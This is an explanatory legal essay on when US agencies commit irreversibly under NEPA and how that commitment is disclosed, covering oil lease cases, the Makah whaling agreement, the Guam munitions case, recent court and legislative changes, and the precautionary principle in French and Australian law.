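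The trial court had set aside every lease. It thought NSO terms offered little protection because officials could modify them in writing, and it feared a "piecemeal invasion of the forests". The appeals court disagreed, reasoning that lifting an NSO term is the same as selling a lease without one, so it would itself require an EIS.

The Ninth Circuit held that an NSO lease gives its buyer "a right of first refusal". If the government ever opens the surface, the leaseholder has priority, but the lease doesn't oblige the government to open it. Until then the company can reach the oil only by drilling at a slant from other land, or from wells elsewhere over the same reservoir. The court compared the lease to a preliminary permit for a hydroelectric project on the Tuolumne River in California, which preserved the applicant's priority without letting it onto federal land. It also cited a 1977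 Tenth Circuit case about a contract to supply water. That contract committed nothing because it depended on a later EIS and the Interior Secretary's approval, whereas the water options in *Andrus* had kept the government from "unilaterally changing its mind".

The standard leases let officials set the season for work, limit how often trucks used a road, and move a well away from a steep slope. But the main clause allowed only reasonable conditions that were "not inconsistent with the purposes for which this lease is issued". The purpose was to produce oil and gas, so a condition that stopped all drilling and roadbuilding would contradict the lease. The court also doubted that officials could make the damage insignificant through regulation. Its earlier cases require an agency to write an EIS if "substantial questions" remain about whether the agency's measures will prevent significant effects.

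Every lease also let the government forbid activity that was likely to jeopardize a protected species, according to the Justice Department's *Brief for the Federal Respondents in Opposition*, filed when the oil companies asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. This power was narrow, since it presumably didn't cover a well that would ruin a trout stream without jeopardizing a listed species.

The court also reasoned that after selling a standard lease, the government can no longer choose to do nothing, so a later EIS would have to analyze an alternative that no longer exists. The government objected, as in the Palisades case, that it couldn't predict what the companies would do. The judges replied that NEPA was meant to prevent agencies from choosing to "approve now and ask questions later", and that an agency in doubt could sell NSO leases instead. All three judges agreed on the NEPA ruling,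 but they split over the majority's finding that the government had also breached the Endangered Species Act.

The Justice Department told the Supreme Court that the ruling was wrong but that a review would be premature. The department had not contested the ruling on roadless land, about half of the area. Its remaining disagreement was more about harm than about when a decision becomes a commitment. It argued that drilling on land with roads would do no significant harm, a claim for which the Ninth Circuit had found no evidence. The Supreme Court declined the case in 1989.

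### When refusal is legal but unlikely

The ruling on NSO leases depends on a presumption that agencies will obey the law later. This is reasonable for judges, who would otherwise have to strike down a lawful sale because of a breach that hasn't happened, and opponents can sue if it does. But NEPA only requires an agency to write the EIS, so the agency can write an excellent one and still approve the wells.

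Approving a project might even be right once most of the money has been spent. Suppose a gas field would bring in 100, cost 80 to develop and do harm worth 30. An official deciding at the start would refuse, because the project's net value is minus 10. Now suppose the company buys an NSO lease and spends 60 of the 80 on surveys, equipment and wells on neighbouring land before it asks for access to the surface. With only 20 left to spend, approval yields 100 minus 20 minus 30, or 50, while refusal yields nothing. An official with the same values should now approve the project, despite being legally free to refuse. Nobody has acted in bad faith, and the harm is as large as before. Judge Wright described this shift in the breeder case.

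Officials in real cases face other pressures. A county may already be counting on its share of the revenue, and an official who refuses may have to explain why the agency sold the lease at all.

An NSO lease limits the problem, since a company that can't use the surface has fewer ways to spend money there. Anyone can apply the rule by reading the lease, a large advantage for companies and courts. But the rule measures only legal power, and an agency can keep its authority to preclude development long after it has become unwilling to use it.

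### How concrete the plans are

The Tenth Circuit, which covers Wyoming and New Mexico, gave more weight to what an agency can know at the leasing stage. In *Park County Resources Council v. U.S. Department of Agriculture* (1987), it refused to hold that leasing national forest land always requires an EIS. According to the Justice Department, the court found only that the development plans in this case "were not concrete enough at the leasing stage". The oil companies in *Conner* saw a conflict between the appeals courts, but the Department thought different facts could explain the different results. It pointed out that the Palisades, unlike the land in *Park County*, was an area the Forest Service had set aside for study as possible wilderness.

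The two cases differed in their reasoning as well as their facts. The court in the Palisades case treated not knowing the plans as a reason to keep the veto, while the court in *Park County* treated it as a reason the EIS could wait.

The Tenth Circuit moved closer to the other courts in *New Mexico ex rel. Richardson v. BLM* (2009), which concerned Otero Mesa, a stretch of desert grassland in southern New Mexico. BLM wanted to wait until a company applied to drill before studying particular sites. The court rejected any fixed rule about when this study must happen, and considered both whether the lease was an irretrievable commitment and whether BLM could already foresee the effects. Exploration on neighboring land had found gas, and the company had plans for about thirty wells, so the effects were foreseeable enough to study. Because BLM could not prevent them after selling the lease, it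 had to study them before the sale.

This approach works well when what the agency knows and what the lease commits lead to the same conclusion. It gives less guidance about a standard lease in an unexplored area. *Park County*'s reasoning might allow the sale without an EIS, but the Palisades ruling would not. The Palisades rule looks better here, because the government would otherwise give up its power to refuse activities on the lease before it had any idea which ones it might want to prevent.

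### Promises made before the study

In the leasing cases, the government owned the land and could give permission itself. The Ninth Circuit's *Metcalf v. Daley* (2000) concerned a federal promise to seek permission from the International Whaling Commission. The Makah, a Washington State tribe with a 1,500-year-old whaling tradition and a treaty right to hunt whales, wanted to resume hunting after the gray whale recovered. They needed a quota from the Commission and asked the federal government to seek one for them.

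In March 1996 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) signed an agreement to propose the quota without having published any environmental review. The United States withdrew the proposal that June when it realized that it lacked the necessary three-quarters majority. A year later a lawyer for two groups that opposed the hunt complained that the government had violated NEPA. NOAA promised an environmental assessment and circulated a draft 28 days later. It signed a new agreement with the tribe on 13 October 1997 and issued the final assessment, which found no significant impact, four days later. The Commission's meeting opened the next day. The delegates approved a joint quota for the Makah and a Siberian people.

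The commitment in this case was NOAA's written promise to support the hunt. The agreement didn't entitle the tribe to kill any whales, and the Commission could have refused the quota, as it was about to do in 1996. The court nevertheless ruled against the government by two votes to one. *Metcalf v. Daley* (2000), the Environmental Law Reporter's digest of the case, reports the holding that the assessment was "untimely and inadequate". The judges wrote that "the die already had been cast" by the time NOAA finished the assessment, because the agency had already made its promise.

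This fits awkwardly with the presumption in *Conner*. In *Metcalf* the court quoted an older ruling that NEPA assumes "an institutional bias within an agency proposing a project". The two positions are compatible if judges trust agencies to carry out a study except when the agency has already signed a contract to support one answer. The written, dated promise probably helped the challengers, because an official's private determination to approve an NSO lessee's wells would be much harder to prove.

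The court only required NOAA to do a new assessment, and the government then approved the hunt again. In *Anderson v. Evans*, the same court, the Ninth Circuit, found that substantial questions remained and required a full EIS.

California's Supreme Court went further in *Save Tara v. City of West Hollywood* (2008). The city owned an old house that residents called Tara, and it signed an agreement with developers who planned to build housing for low-income seniors there. The agreement was conditional on compliance with the California Environmental Quality Act, so its terms resembled those of the conditional water contract that the Tenth Circuit had found harmless. But the city had also agreed to lend the developers nearly half a million dollars up front, which it would not get back if it refused the project. It had publicly said it would carry out the project, and it had started to relocate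 the tenants.

The court considered whether West Hollywood had committed itself "as a practical matter" so far that it had effectively ruled out alternatives, including not building. It looked at all the circumstances around the contract and concluded that the city had. It rejected the simpler rules that each side might have liked. If every agreement with a developer counted as approval, cities could hardly negotiate, and if a condition about environmental review always kept an agreement from counting, cities could sign first and treat the review as a formality.

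That approach takes account of the spending that made refusal wasteful in the gas-field example. It also fits California's idea of irreversible change, which depends on what people are likely to do. But it makes outcomes harder to predict. A lawyer can check a lease for a refusal clause in an afternoon, but has to guess how a judge will weigh a loan, a press release and some relocated tenants. Officials may also respond to the test by saying less in public while spending just as much.

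### The Guam case and the right to sue

Finding the point of commitment does little good if nobody can go to court at that point. Most NEPA plaintiffs have to challenge a "final agency action" under the Administrative Procedure Act. The Supreme Court defined this in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) as an action that completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. The Supreme Court case *Department of the Air Force v. Prutehi Guahan* (2025, No. 25-579) could show how much the point of finality can differ from the point of commitment.

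The Air Force wants to keep burning and detonating old munitions in the open at Tarague Beach on Guam, above the aquifer that supplies most of the island's drinking water. In May 2021, it applied to Guam's environmental agency to renew the hazardous-waste permit it needs, without first doing a NEPA review. The old permit remains in effect while the renewal is pending, according to Oyez, a Supreme Court archive. The agency still hasn't decided, according to JD Supra, a legal commentary site. Prutehi Guahan, a local nonprofit, sued in January 2022.

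The trial court dismissed the suit, partly because it didn't consider the application final. The Ninth Circuit reversed by two votes to one, holding that the decision to seek renewal was final and that the Air Force should have done the NEPA review first, according to *Supreme Court Poised to Opine on Threshold for Administrative Procedure Act Review*, a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The Supreme Court agreed in March 2026 to hear the case.

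The parties disagree about what the decision was. Prutehi Guahan's *Brief in Opposition* (2026) argues that it was the choice to dispose of munitions at this site, by these methods, for three years, and that the application only reflects that choice. The government argues that the application opens a process in which Guam's officials can demand changes or refuse, so the plan is still a "moving target". Its lawyer also warned at oral argument on 7 October that people would sue repeatedly as the terms changed.

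The justices probed weak points on both sides of the timing problem, according to Howard University News Service's *From Tarague Beach to the Supreme Court, Guam Waste Fight Tests When*. Chief Justice John Roberts asked whether the Air Force's action would never be final or reviewable. The government's lawyer answered that the application itself would never become final. That concession is significant because Guam's regulator is not a federal agency, so its approval of the permit would not require an EIS. Justice Sonia Sotomayor worried that a late ruling could "unravel perhaps years of work". Justice Brett Kavanaugh thought it "completely counterintuitive" that the Air Force might complete the permit process before beginning a NEPA review.

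Law360's *Justices Wary Of Prolonging Guam Ammo Disposal Suit* reported that the Court seemed reluctant to bar the challenge just because the permit was still pending. But questions at argument do not reliably predict votes, and the docket showed no decision as of 1 December 2026. In *Seven County* (2025), the Court had also told judges to defer more to agencies in NEPA cases.

Like NOAA in *Metcalf*, the Air Force settled on a course and then asked another body for permission. If the government wins on finality, an agency in that position could commit itself before anyone has a right to sue. If the nonprofit wins, the agency would have to complete its NEPA review before applying for permission. The Court could also leave much of this undecided by ruling that the hazardous-waste permit process replaces NEPA review.

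### A procedure, and a dam to try it on

The decisions so far support a fairly simple way of locating the point of commitment:

1. List every step that gives someone a right, spends money or makes a promise. Include applications to other authorities.
2. For each step, read the documents to see whether the decision-maker could still refuse the whole activity afterwards. A power to impose reasonable conditions is not enough, and a power to refuse on one ground protects only against that kind of harm.
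3. If the power to refuse survives, find out who can give it up later and whether that would require a new review.
4. Estimate what refusal would cost by then, counting money already spent, people already moved and promises already made.
5. Pick the earliest step after which refusal is legally impossible or no longer realistic, and finish the study before that step.
6. Check separately whether anyone could challenge the step in court when it happens.

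A proposed dam in a canyon on federal land might go through three stages. First, the agency gives a company a permit that holds its place in line while it collects data. Next, the agency signs a lease that lets the company build a dam, subject to reasonable conditions. Finally, the agency approves the construction plans, and the company builds the dam and floods the canyon.

When an agency leases land for a dam, it commits itself by signing the lease, because after that it can move the spillway but can't refuse the dam. It therefore has to complete the environmental impact statement (EIS) before signing, even though it hasn't seen a final design.

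If the agency wants to wait for the design, it can reserve the right in the lease to reject any dam after seeing the plans. Under *Conner*, the agency then doesn't commit itself until the third stage. But suppose that during the first stage the agency also lent the company $20 million, which the company repays only if it builds the dam, and bought out the canyon's ranchers. A federal court that read only the lease would probably still choose the third stage, unless it found a written promise like the one in *Metcalf*. A court that used the *Save Tara* test could well decide that the agency had committed itself in the first stage, before anyone had drafted the lease.

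## Disclosing irreversible commitments in an environmental impact statement

An agency that has identified its point of commitment must still describe in the EIS what it is about to commit. NEPA doesn't set a length or method for this description, and agencies usually give it a short, separate passage. Some of these passages help readers choose between proposals, but many don't.

### A list of steel and a decaying ranch

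The 2019 California report on a development scheme is an example of a thin disclosure. Its list of lumber, gravel, steel and water is accurate, but almost any building on any site would use the same materials, so a council member can't use the list to choose between this scheme, a smaller one and a different piece of land. At most it helps with the choice between building and not building, and people rarely make that choice based on these materials.

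BLM took more care in its statement for the historic ranch. The statement covered both the damage from new buildings and the decay that would follow from doing nothing, so a reader can weigh some lost soil against some lost history. Someone who cares more about undisturbed ground than about old buildings might still prefer to do nothing, knowing that the old buildings would decay.

The practical difference is that BLM's entries change from one alternative to the next. An official drafting the passage can quickly check whether an entry would read the same for every alternative. If it would, it won't help anyone choose between them.

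In its statement, the agency considering the canyon dam could go beyond listing concrete, diesel and labor and describe the following losses, with figures invented here for illustration. The reservoir would drown nine miles of canyon and forty recorded archaeological sites, which nobody could restore. Silt would bury the canyon floor, so removing the dam after fifty years would bring back the river, but the floor might not recover for centuries. The agency would give up its power to refuse the dam when it signs the lease in March, years before the water rises. Refusing the dam would also cause an irreversible loss, because the region would burn gas that the dam would have saved.

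Clause (v) doesn't clearly require an environmental impact statement to include the date of the lease, but opponents who know it can tell how long they have to object.

### Lawsuits about the passage itself

Courts often quote clause (v) in NEPA opinions, mostly in disputes over timing such as *Conner* and *Metcalf*. They appear to have decided few cases on the quality of the clause (v) passage itself, and plaintiffs tend to attack other parts of the document. *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)*, a yearly review by the environmental lawyers Danko, Hernandez and Wagner, counted 32 substantive NEPA decisions from the federal appeals courts in 2025. Of these, 22 dealt with how an agency had assessed a project's impacts and nine with its choice of alternatives. Fifteen of the decisions concerned the shorter environmental assessment, which doesn't have to contain a clause (v) passage.

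Plaintiffs who want to save a canyon from a dam usually have stronger arguments than a complaint about clause (v), which covers irreversible commitments. They can argue that the agency underestimated the flooding or ignored a smaller dam, and either argument could win a new EIS. If the agency has fully described the flooding under environmental effects, a judge has little reason to reject the EIS for not listing the canyon again as an irreversible commitment, and courts reviewing agencies generally disregard harmless errors. Agencies therefore face little legal pressure to improve these passages, which may be why they still list materials such as steel.

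### The ski resort and the mule deer

Even a perfect disclosure of irreversible commitments doesn't oblige an agency to refuse a project. The leading case is *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), in which the Forest Service was considering a permit for a ski resort on Sandy Butte, a mountain in a national forest in Washington State. A large mule deer herd migrated through the land below. The Forest Service expected the herd to shrink by no more than 15 percent, while the state's game department feared the herd could shrink by half.

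The Ninth Circuit ruled that the Forest Service needed a fully developed plan for reducing the damage before it could issue the permit. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that NEPA prohibits "uninformed" decisions, not "unwise" ones. He said the Forest Service would not have violated the Act if it had followed the procedure and then decided that skiing was worth the loss of the entire herd.

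NEPA would not have stopped the project, although other laws might have. In 1969, Congress dropped a requirement that agencies find irreversible commitments "warranted" and settled for requiring them to describe those commitments.

In *Robertson*, the Court read the item on unavoidable effects in the statute's list as requiring a reasonably complete discussion of ways to avoid them, because otherwise nobody could tell which effects were unavoidable. Clause (v) could be read the same way, since an agency can't sensibly call a loss irreversible without saying what it would take to reverse it. The Court didn't address that point.

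The opinion also explains how an EIS can matter even though it has no binding force. Much of the expected harm to the deer would have come from development on private land around the resort, which the county and state controlled, not the Forest Service. Those governments could learn of the harm from an EIS in time to act. This kind of disclosure works only if someone else has the power and the will to respond.

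### An eighty-eight-mile railroad

The Supreme Court narrowed NEPA further on 29 May 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. The Surface Transportation Board, which regulates railroads, had approved an 88-mile line to connect the oil fields of Utah's Uinta Basin to the national network. The Board's EIS ran to more than 3,600 pages, but the D.C. Circuit set the approval aside, partly because it found that the Board had not looked closely enough at the drilling the line would encourage and the refining of the oil at the other end. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent.

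Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that judges should accept an agency's choices about the depth and breadth of its study if they fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness". Waters (2026) writes in *How Federal Courts Set the Scope of NEPA review* that courts consider whether the agency gave the required issues appropriate attention, not whether they agree with its decision.

The Board also didn't have to study the wells and refineries, because they were separate projects, distant in time or place, that it did not regulate. Three justices agreed with the result on the narrower ground that the Board had no power to reject the railroad over harm from the oil.

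The ruling on separate projects could especially affect irreversible losses. Extracted oil can't be put back, even if a later government removes the railroad that carried it. Yet an agency that follows the ruling closely could list the steel in the rails as committed and leave out the oil they were built to carry. In the 1973 breeder reactor case, by contrast, the D.C. Circuit required a study of a whole program because early spending would close off later choices. One reply is that whoever approves the wells can study them then. That works if a federal agency has to approve the wells and can still refuse, but a well on private land may need no federal approval.

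*Seven County* also weakened the remedy. The Court said that a flawed EIS doesn't necessarily require a judge to set aside the project's approval, at least if there is no reason to think a fuller statement might have led the agency to refuse. Under *Robertson*, an agency may knowingly accept a permanent loss. If it seems ready to do so, a plaintiff who shows that the EIS didn't describe the loss properly may still fail to overturn the approval.

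### How agencies have fared since

Danko and colleagues list 13 appellate decisions that followed *Seven County* in 2025, and report that agencies succeeded in all but one. The list includes one partial loss, over an Alaskan oil project, and one outright loss, over a land exchange. The lawyers exclude the land exchange case from their statistics because the majority didn't rule on NEPA. On NEPA claims alone, agencies won 11 cases and partly won one.

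The lawyers count 22 agency wins, three losses and six mixed results for the whole year. Their totals imply that agencies won outright in about eleven of the nineteen decisions before the ruling, though these numbers are rough because some of the paper's tallies don't agree with each other. Agencies won much more often after the ruling, but there were few cases, and some of the later winners would surely have won anyway. The Supreme Court has heard 18 NEPA cases and has sided with the agency every time. The lawyers count by calendar year, so a comparable figure for 2026 is not yet available.

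The Bureau of Land Management (BLM) partly lost a challenge to its approval of Willow, an oil project on federal land in Alaska. BLM had based its review on full development of the company's leases, then approved a smaller version without properly explaining why. The Ninth Circuit sent the decision back for a better explanation but let the approval stand.

In other cases, courts applied the railroad ruling roughly as expected. The D.C. Circuit held that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which approves interstate gas pipelines, didn't have to review a power company's new gas turbine as a connected project, because the Commission had no jurisdiction over the turbine. The Tenth Circuit held that NEPA didn't require BLM to study whether removing wild horse herds would lead to more grazing, although the agency lost the case under a separate law that protects the horses.

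Judges were already reluctant to undo approvals before *Seven County*. In three cases about remedies from early 2025, appeals courts left the agencies' actions in place. One involved leases, the classic example of an irreversible commitment. The Ninth Circuit decided that canceling some lease sales would cause more disruption than the agency's procedural errors justified, since the agency could correct the errors without undoing the sales. Weighing disruption against error is sensible when the errors are minor. But the more a commitment has set in motion, the more disruptive it is to cancel, so this approach favors agencies that commit early.

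### What the handbooks now hold

While the courts were reviewing agencies less strictly, the executive branch withdrew most of the detailed rules. President Trump's order of 20 January 2025 revoked the 1977 order under which the Council on Environmental Quality had issued regulations binding on every agency. The Council's repeal of those regulations took effect that April and became final in January 2026.

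The Interior Department, whose BLM sells the oil and gas leases, followed on 24 February 2026. Its final rule, *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026), kept regulations on emergencies, categories of action excluded from review, and documents that applicants or contractors prepare. The rule also added provisions on which agencies lead and cooperate in a review, and moved nearly everything else to a handbook outside the Code of Federal Regulations. The department rescinded about 80 percent of its old NEPA regulations, according to its *National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* page. It said it used a handbook because it can change one faster than a regulation.

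The duty to describe irreversible commitments survives because it is in the statute, and the department restated it in the final rule. (Its paraphrase, like the Council's, leaves out the word "Federal".)

No government-wide definition of the two adjectives exists. The Council's former regulations repeated the phrase without explaining it, and the subjects Interior kept in its regulations would not naturally include a definition either. Agencies develop working definitions in practice, as BLM did with gravel and juniper, and can vary them in each new statement. An agency could probably count almost nothing as irreversible without breaking any regulation, though it would still have to persuade a judge that its reading was reasonable.

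Interior made a smaller change that may affect more land. It excludes many routine actions from review unless "extraordinary circumstances" apply, and it removed "unresolved conflicts concerning alternative uses of available resources" from the list of those circumstances. That wording is close to a description of an irretrievable commitment, and a dispute over whether cattle or wildlife should get the forage on a piece of land might have qualified. Interior also removed a reference to highly controversial effects. It explained that people had misread the controversy test as covering any controversy, and that another item already covers highly uncertain effects and unknown risks. That item doesn't obviously cover the forage dispute, because there may be no uncertainty about what the cattle would eat.

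### From the SPEED Act to the law of December 2026

The House passed the SPEED Act, a bill to shorten NEPA reviews and limit lawsuits, by 221 votes to 196 on 18 December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Permitting Revamp Passes House, Faces Fresh Test in Senate*, 2025). It never became law under that name. Four senators from both parties introduced a broader bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, on 30 September 2026. It builds on the SPEED Act, according to a summary by ClearPath Action, a supporter (*Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (S. 5653)*, 2026). The Senate passed the new bill by 62 votes to 33 in November (Geman, *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill*, 2026), and the House followed on 1 December. President Trump signed it two days later (White House, *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law*, 2026).

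The bill seems to keep clause (v). As introduced, it mostly changed terminology and cross-references in the section of NEPA that contains the clause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026). The bigger changes concern the document's purpose and the consequences of errors in it. The U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), the version the sponsors put forward in November, writes *Robertson* into the statute by making the result of a NEPA review an "informational document" and adding that nothing in the Act "mandates a particular outcome".

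On remedies the November text goes well beyond *Seven County*. Bookbinder (2026), in *The Managers’ Amendment to the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act*, a memo by a critic of the bill, points out that courts could no longer set aside a permit because of a flawed review, however bad. They could only send the review back, and meanwhile the project's authorization "shall remain in effect". A company could therefore keep pouring concrete in the canyon while the agency rewrote its paragraph about the canyon. Bookbinder expects agencies to respond by putting minimal effort into reviews, and imagines a two-page EIS that nobody bothers to challenge. (Senator Jackson's staff also expected two pages, in 1969, for a finding that was supposed to carry more weight.)

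He may be exaggerating how far agencies would go, since officials also answer to Congress, the press and their own scientists. Still, his account of the incentive looks right. If losing in court means only more paperwork, an agency has less reason to do the work properly the first time.

Other provisions limit what goes into the record and who can challenge it. According to Bookbinder, agencies don't have to consider research that becomes public after they announce a review. Waters (2026) writes in *What NEPA reform could mean for habitat review* that under the bill, an EIS would leave out effects from separate projects, much as *Seven County* already allowed. People can now sue only if they took part in the comment period, unless that period came before the law, according to the Senate ENR and EPW Democrats' *Summary of Changes Contained in Substitute Amendment*. In an earlier memo, *Bipartisan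 American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, Bookbinder (2026) noted that the bill also cut the time to sue from six years to 150 days. He thought this mattered less than it sounds, because plaintiffs who have followed a project usually file quickly.

The law also makes permits harder to revoke. Geman reported that this was a priority for renewable energy groups and for Democrats who objected to the Trump administration's obstruction of renewable energy projects. But it makes approval more of an irreversible commitment, just as courts lose much of their power over the environmental impact statement, which is supposed to describe such commitments.

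The bill as introduced gives agencies 180 days to revise their NEPA procedures. If the enacted law keeps that deadline, Interior will have to revise its new handbook by about the start of June 2027, and could define "irreversible" and "irretrievable" then.

### Whether disclosure is worth the trouble

Supporters of NEPA argue that it makes agencies "look before they leap", in the words of the House Natural Resources Committee Democrats, and has prevented costly mistakes. The Palisades leases offer some evidence for this, since the Forest Service kept its power to refuse development on the most fragile land before any court ordered it to. But the Palisades document was a short assessment, not an EIS, so it better supports considering irreversibility early than preparing a long EIS.

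Critics see mostly delay and expense. In a memo on the SPEED Act, the House Natural Resources Committee (2025) cited an estimate that environmental analysis adds $4.2 million to the average project's costs. That is about 0.2% of the budget for a $2 billion transmission line, but more than 20% for a $20 million road. The estimate covers all the environmental analysis, and a few paragraphs under clause (v) can't account for much of it.

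Delay can also cause permanent losses, as Sunstein's oil example showed. C2ES Action (2026), the advocacy partner of a climate and energy policy group, supported the new law partly because modeling it helped commission found that faster approvals would cut the power sector's carbon emissions. Carbon dioxide emitted because of permitting delays for a transmission line is as hard to recover as the soil under a new substation. In a letter quoted in Latitude Media's *House passes SPEED Act, a first step toward broader permitting reform*, environmental groups called the idea that NEPA is the main cause of delay a "persistent myth".

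The litigation figures don't settle this argument. Appeals courts decided 471 NEPA cases from 2006 to 2025, or about two dozen a year for the whole federal government. That seems low, but the count leaves out the delay when an agency that fears a lawsuit writes a thousand pages to avoid one, as some may. The benefits are just as hard to count, because if an official drops a bad dam to avoid describing it in public, researchers have no project to study.

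Cutting the clause (v) passage alone would save almost no time, because it is short and even a good one takes an expert a few days at most. Its weakness is what agencies put in it. Naming the loss, the recovery time and the date of the commitment for each alternative would take little more work than listing materials such as steel, and opponents of the project could at least see what they were about to lose and when.

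## Acting when the threat of irreversible damage is uncertain

An agency can disclose only the losses that someone expects, and sometimes nobody knows whether a loss will happen, as when a company plans to log a forest where a rare frog may live. Lawyers usually deal with this problem through the precautionary principle, which has many versions. *A Precautionary Tale* uses a scheme from the philosopher Per Sandin that divides each version into a threat, an uncertainty, an action and a command. Two versions can treat uncertainty the same way but differ in which threats they cover, or in whether they require officials to act or only allow them to.

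### "Or" in Rio, "and" in France

Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration and the UN climate convention of the same year both cover threats of "serious or irreversible" damage. France's Charter for the Environment, which gained constitutional force in 2005, sets a narrower test. Article 5 applies when damage is scientifically uncertain but could affect the environment in a "serious and irreversible" manner. Public authorities must then assess the risks and adopt provisional, proportionate measures to prevent the damage.

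| | Permanent damage | Repairable damage |
|---|---|---|
| Serious | A fish species dies out in its only lake. Rio: covered. France: covered. | An oil spill closes a fishery for eight years. Rio: covered. France: not covered. |
| Minor | A builder blasts an ordinary boulder. Rio: covered, if read literally. France: not covered. | A road crew muddies a stream for a week. Rio: not covered. France: not covered. |

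In the Rio wording, "or irreversible" adds only cases like the boulder, where the damage is permanent but not serious. The phrase may still be useful, because people often can't tell how serious a permanent loss is until long afterwards. A neglected plant may turn out to contain a useful drug, for example. Permanence would then be a rough sign that a loss could prove serious. That might justify studying the plant before building where it grows, but probably not banning the building.

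The word "irreversible" matters more in the French version, because it excludes the eight-year fishery closure from Article 5. Other rules may still cover the spill, including a general duty of prevention in Article 3 of the Charter. Because the damage must be both serious and irreversible, a challenger also faces two unknowns. Biologists who can't say whether dredging will kill a reef may be even less able to say whether the reef would grow back. The Charter eases this difficulty somewhat by requiring only that the damage *could* be serious and irreversible.

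Courts have adjusted both wordings. In a 2013 challenge to a high-voltage power line, France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, found the suspected link between such lines and childhood leukemia plausible enough for the precautionary principle to apply. For environmental harm that threatens health, it required only that the danger to health be serious, not that the damage be irreversible. The line still went ahead because the court did not find the planned precautions plainly inadequate. In Australia, the Supreme Court of Victoria confirmed in a dispute over development in a drinking-water catchment that the principle covers a risk of either serious or irreversible damage, according to Mondaq's *Rozen v Macedon Ranges Shire Council* (2010).

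### A phone mast in Cheltenham

*Telstra v. Hornsby Shire Council* contains one of the fullest judicial accounts of how to apply the Rio wording. Telstra, an Australian telephone company, wanted to build a mobile phone base station in Cheltenham, a suburb in northwest Sydney with poor coverage. Some residents feared that its electromagnetic emissions would harm their health, and the council refused permission. Telstra appealed to the Land and Environment Court of New South Wales, whose chief judge, Brian Preston, decided the case in March 2006.

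State law followed the Rio wording closely. Preston took that wording to mean that the precautionary principle applies only when there is both a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage and scientific uncertainty about that damage. In a later lecture to Queensland officials, *The Judicial Development of the Precautionary Principle* (2017), Preston restated this method and defended it against critics.

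To judge the threat, a decision-maker considers its geographic scale and magnitude, the value people place on the environment at risk, how soon the effects would arrive and how long they would last. The decision-maker also considers how complex the effects are, whether anyone could manage them by acceptable means, and whether they are reversible and, if so, how slow, difficult and expensive it would be to reverse them. Public concern is relevant if it has a rational basis in evidence.

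Weighing reversibility alongside size and value seems to solve the boulder problem, because the damage is permanent but small, and the boulder has little value.

Scientists never have "full" certainty about anything, so every project would satisfy the uncertainty condition if it were read literally. Preston instead required considerable uncertainty. He also required the suspected danger to be scientifically plausible, which excludes speculation but allows a carefully built hypothesis that only a minority of scientists support. If damage is close to certain, officials should prevent it in the ordinary way and don't need the precautionary principle.

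The two conditions interact. The sensible version of the idea is that the graver the possible damage, the less sure anyone has to be that it is coming. (The lecture also states that graver damage requires *less* scientific uncertainty, which is hard to reconcile with asking for considerable uncertainty about serious damage.)

Once a challenger has established both conditions, the burden of proof shifts to the developer, who must show that the threat doesn't exist or is negligible. If the developer can't, the decision-maker must assume that the damage will happen. Preston reasoned that by the time anyone proves an activity harmful, it may be too late or too expensive to change course. The decision-maker can still approve the application if social and economic factors outweigh the assumed damage.

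Any precaution must also be proportionate. Preston rejected a standard of zero risk and called for a reasonable balance between the cost of a measure and the seriousness and irreversibility of the threat. The more significant and uncertain the threat, the more precaution he thought appropriate.

Telstra won because the threat condition was not met. The predicted emissions were well within the public safety standard. According to a summary by UNEP, the United Nations' environment program, the court found no probative evidence of harm to health or to the area's amenity, and considered the residents' fears unsubstantiated. The court approved the base station with conditions. Preston therefore didn't need the shift in the burden of proof to decide the case, although later courts have adopted it.

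The legal scholar Jacqueline Peel, whose criticisms Preston answers in his lecture, objects that the method puts too much weight on science. If officials may act only on scientifically plausible dangers, people have to bear dangers that science hasn't yet shown to be plausible, even when the activity is worth little to them. She argues that a community's judgment in favor of precaution may have an "equal claim to rationality". Preston replies that the precautionary principle refers to *scientific* certainty, and asks what precaution could address a scientifically implausible threat, other than banning any project that someone claims will cause serious damage.

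His reply works well for Cheltenham, where scientists had studied the emissions and set a standard, but less well for a new, untested chemical, because officials can infer very little about its safety from a lack of evidence. Preston's allowance for minority hypotheses helps only if a scientist has already formed one.

### Four blocks of old forest

Four years later, a challenger met both conditions in *Environment East Gippsland Inc v VicForests* (2010), a case in the Supreme Court of Victoria. VicForests, a state-owned timber business, planned to log four blocks of old-growth forest in the valley of Brown Mountain Creek, and a conservation group with about 420 members sued. The state's logging code required VicForests to comply with the precautionary principle.

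The judge, Robert Osborn, adopted Preston's method. He treated a threat as real if it was not "far-fetched or fanciful", even if it was remote. He required the group to prove the two conditions first, although it wanted to treat them as components of the principle. He also rejected the group's general complaint that VicForests didn't survey old-growth forest before logging. He agreed such surveys were highly desirable, but wanted evidence about particular species in these blocks.

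The group had that evidence for two threatened frogs. The Large Brown Tree Frog had only 79 recorded sightings in Victoria, none since 1993. Graeme Gillespie, an expert on the state's frogs, visited the site and didn't find one. He was still more than 60 percent confident that the species lived in the blocks or passed through them, because the habitat suited it, there were old records nearby and nobody had done a proper survey. He also thought the Giant Burrowing Frog was present. Logging would remove the frogs' shelter, and the hot fires that foresters use to regenerate the forest would probably kill many of those that remained.

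Osborn found that the frogs faced a threat of serious *and* irreversible damage, which would apparently have met the French test too. VicForests pointed to the 100-meter strip of forest it would leave along each side of the creek. Gillespie doubted that this was enough, since the tree frog isn't known to breed in streams. VicForests called no frog specialist, and the judge held that it hadn't shown the threat to be negligible.

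Osborn then considered what the principle required. Surveys in suitable weather would cost little and reduce the uncertainty within a reasonable time. Ian Ferguson, a forestry professor, warned that these blocks held scarce ash-type timber that industry jobs depended on. Osborn answered that he was considering a delay, during which the trees would remain available as timber. The shortage Ferguson described concerned the next fifteen years or so, and surveys would take much less time.

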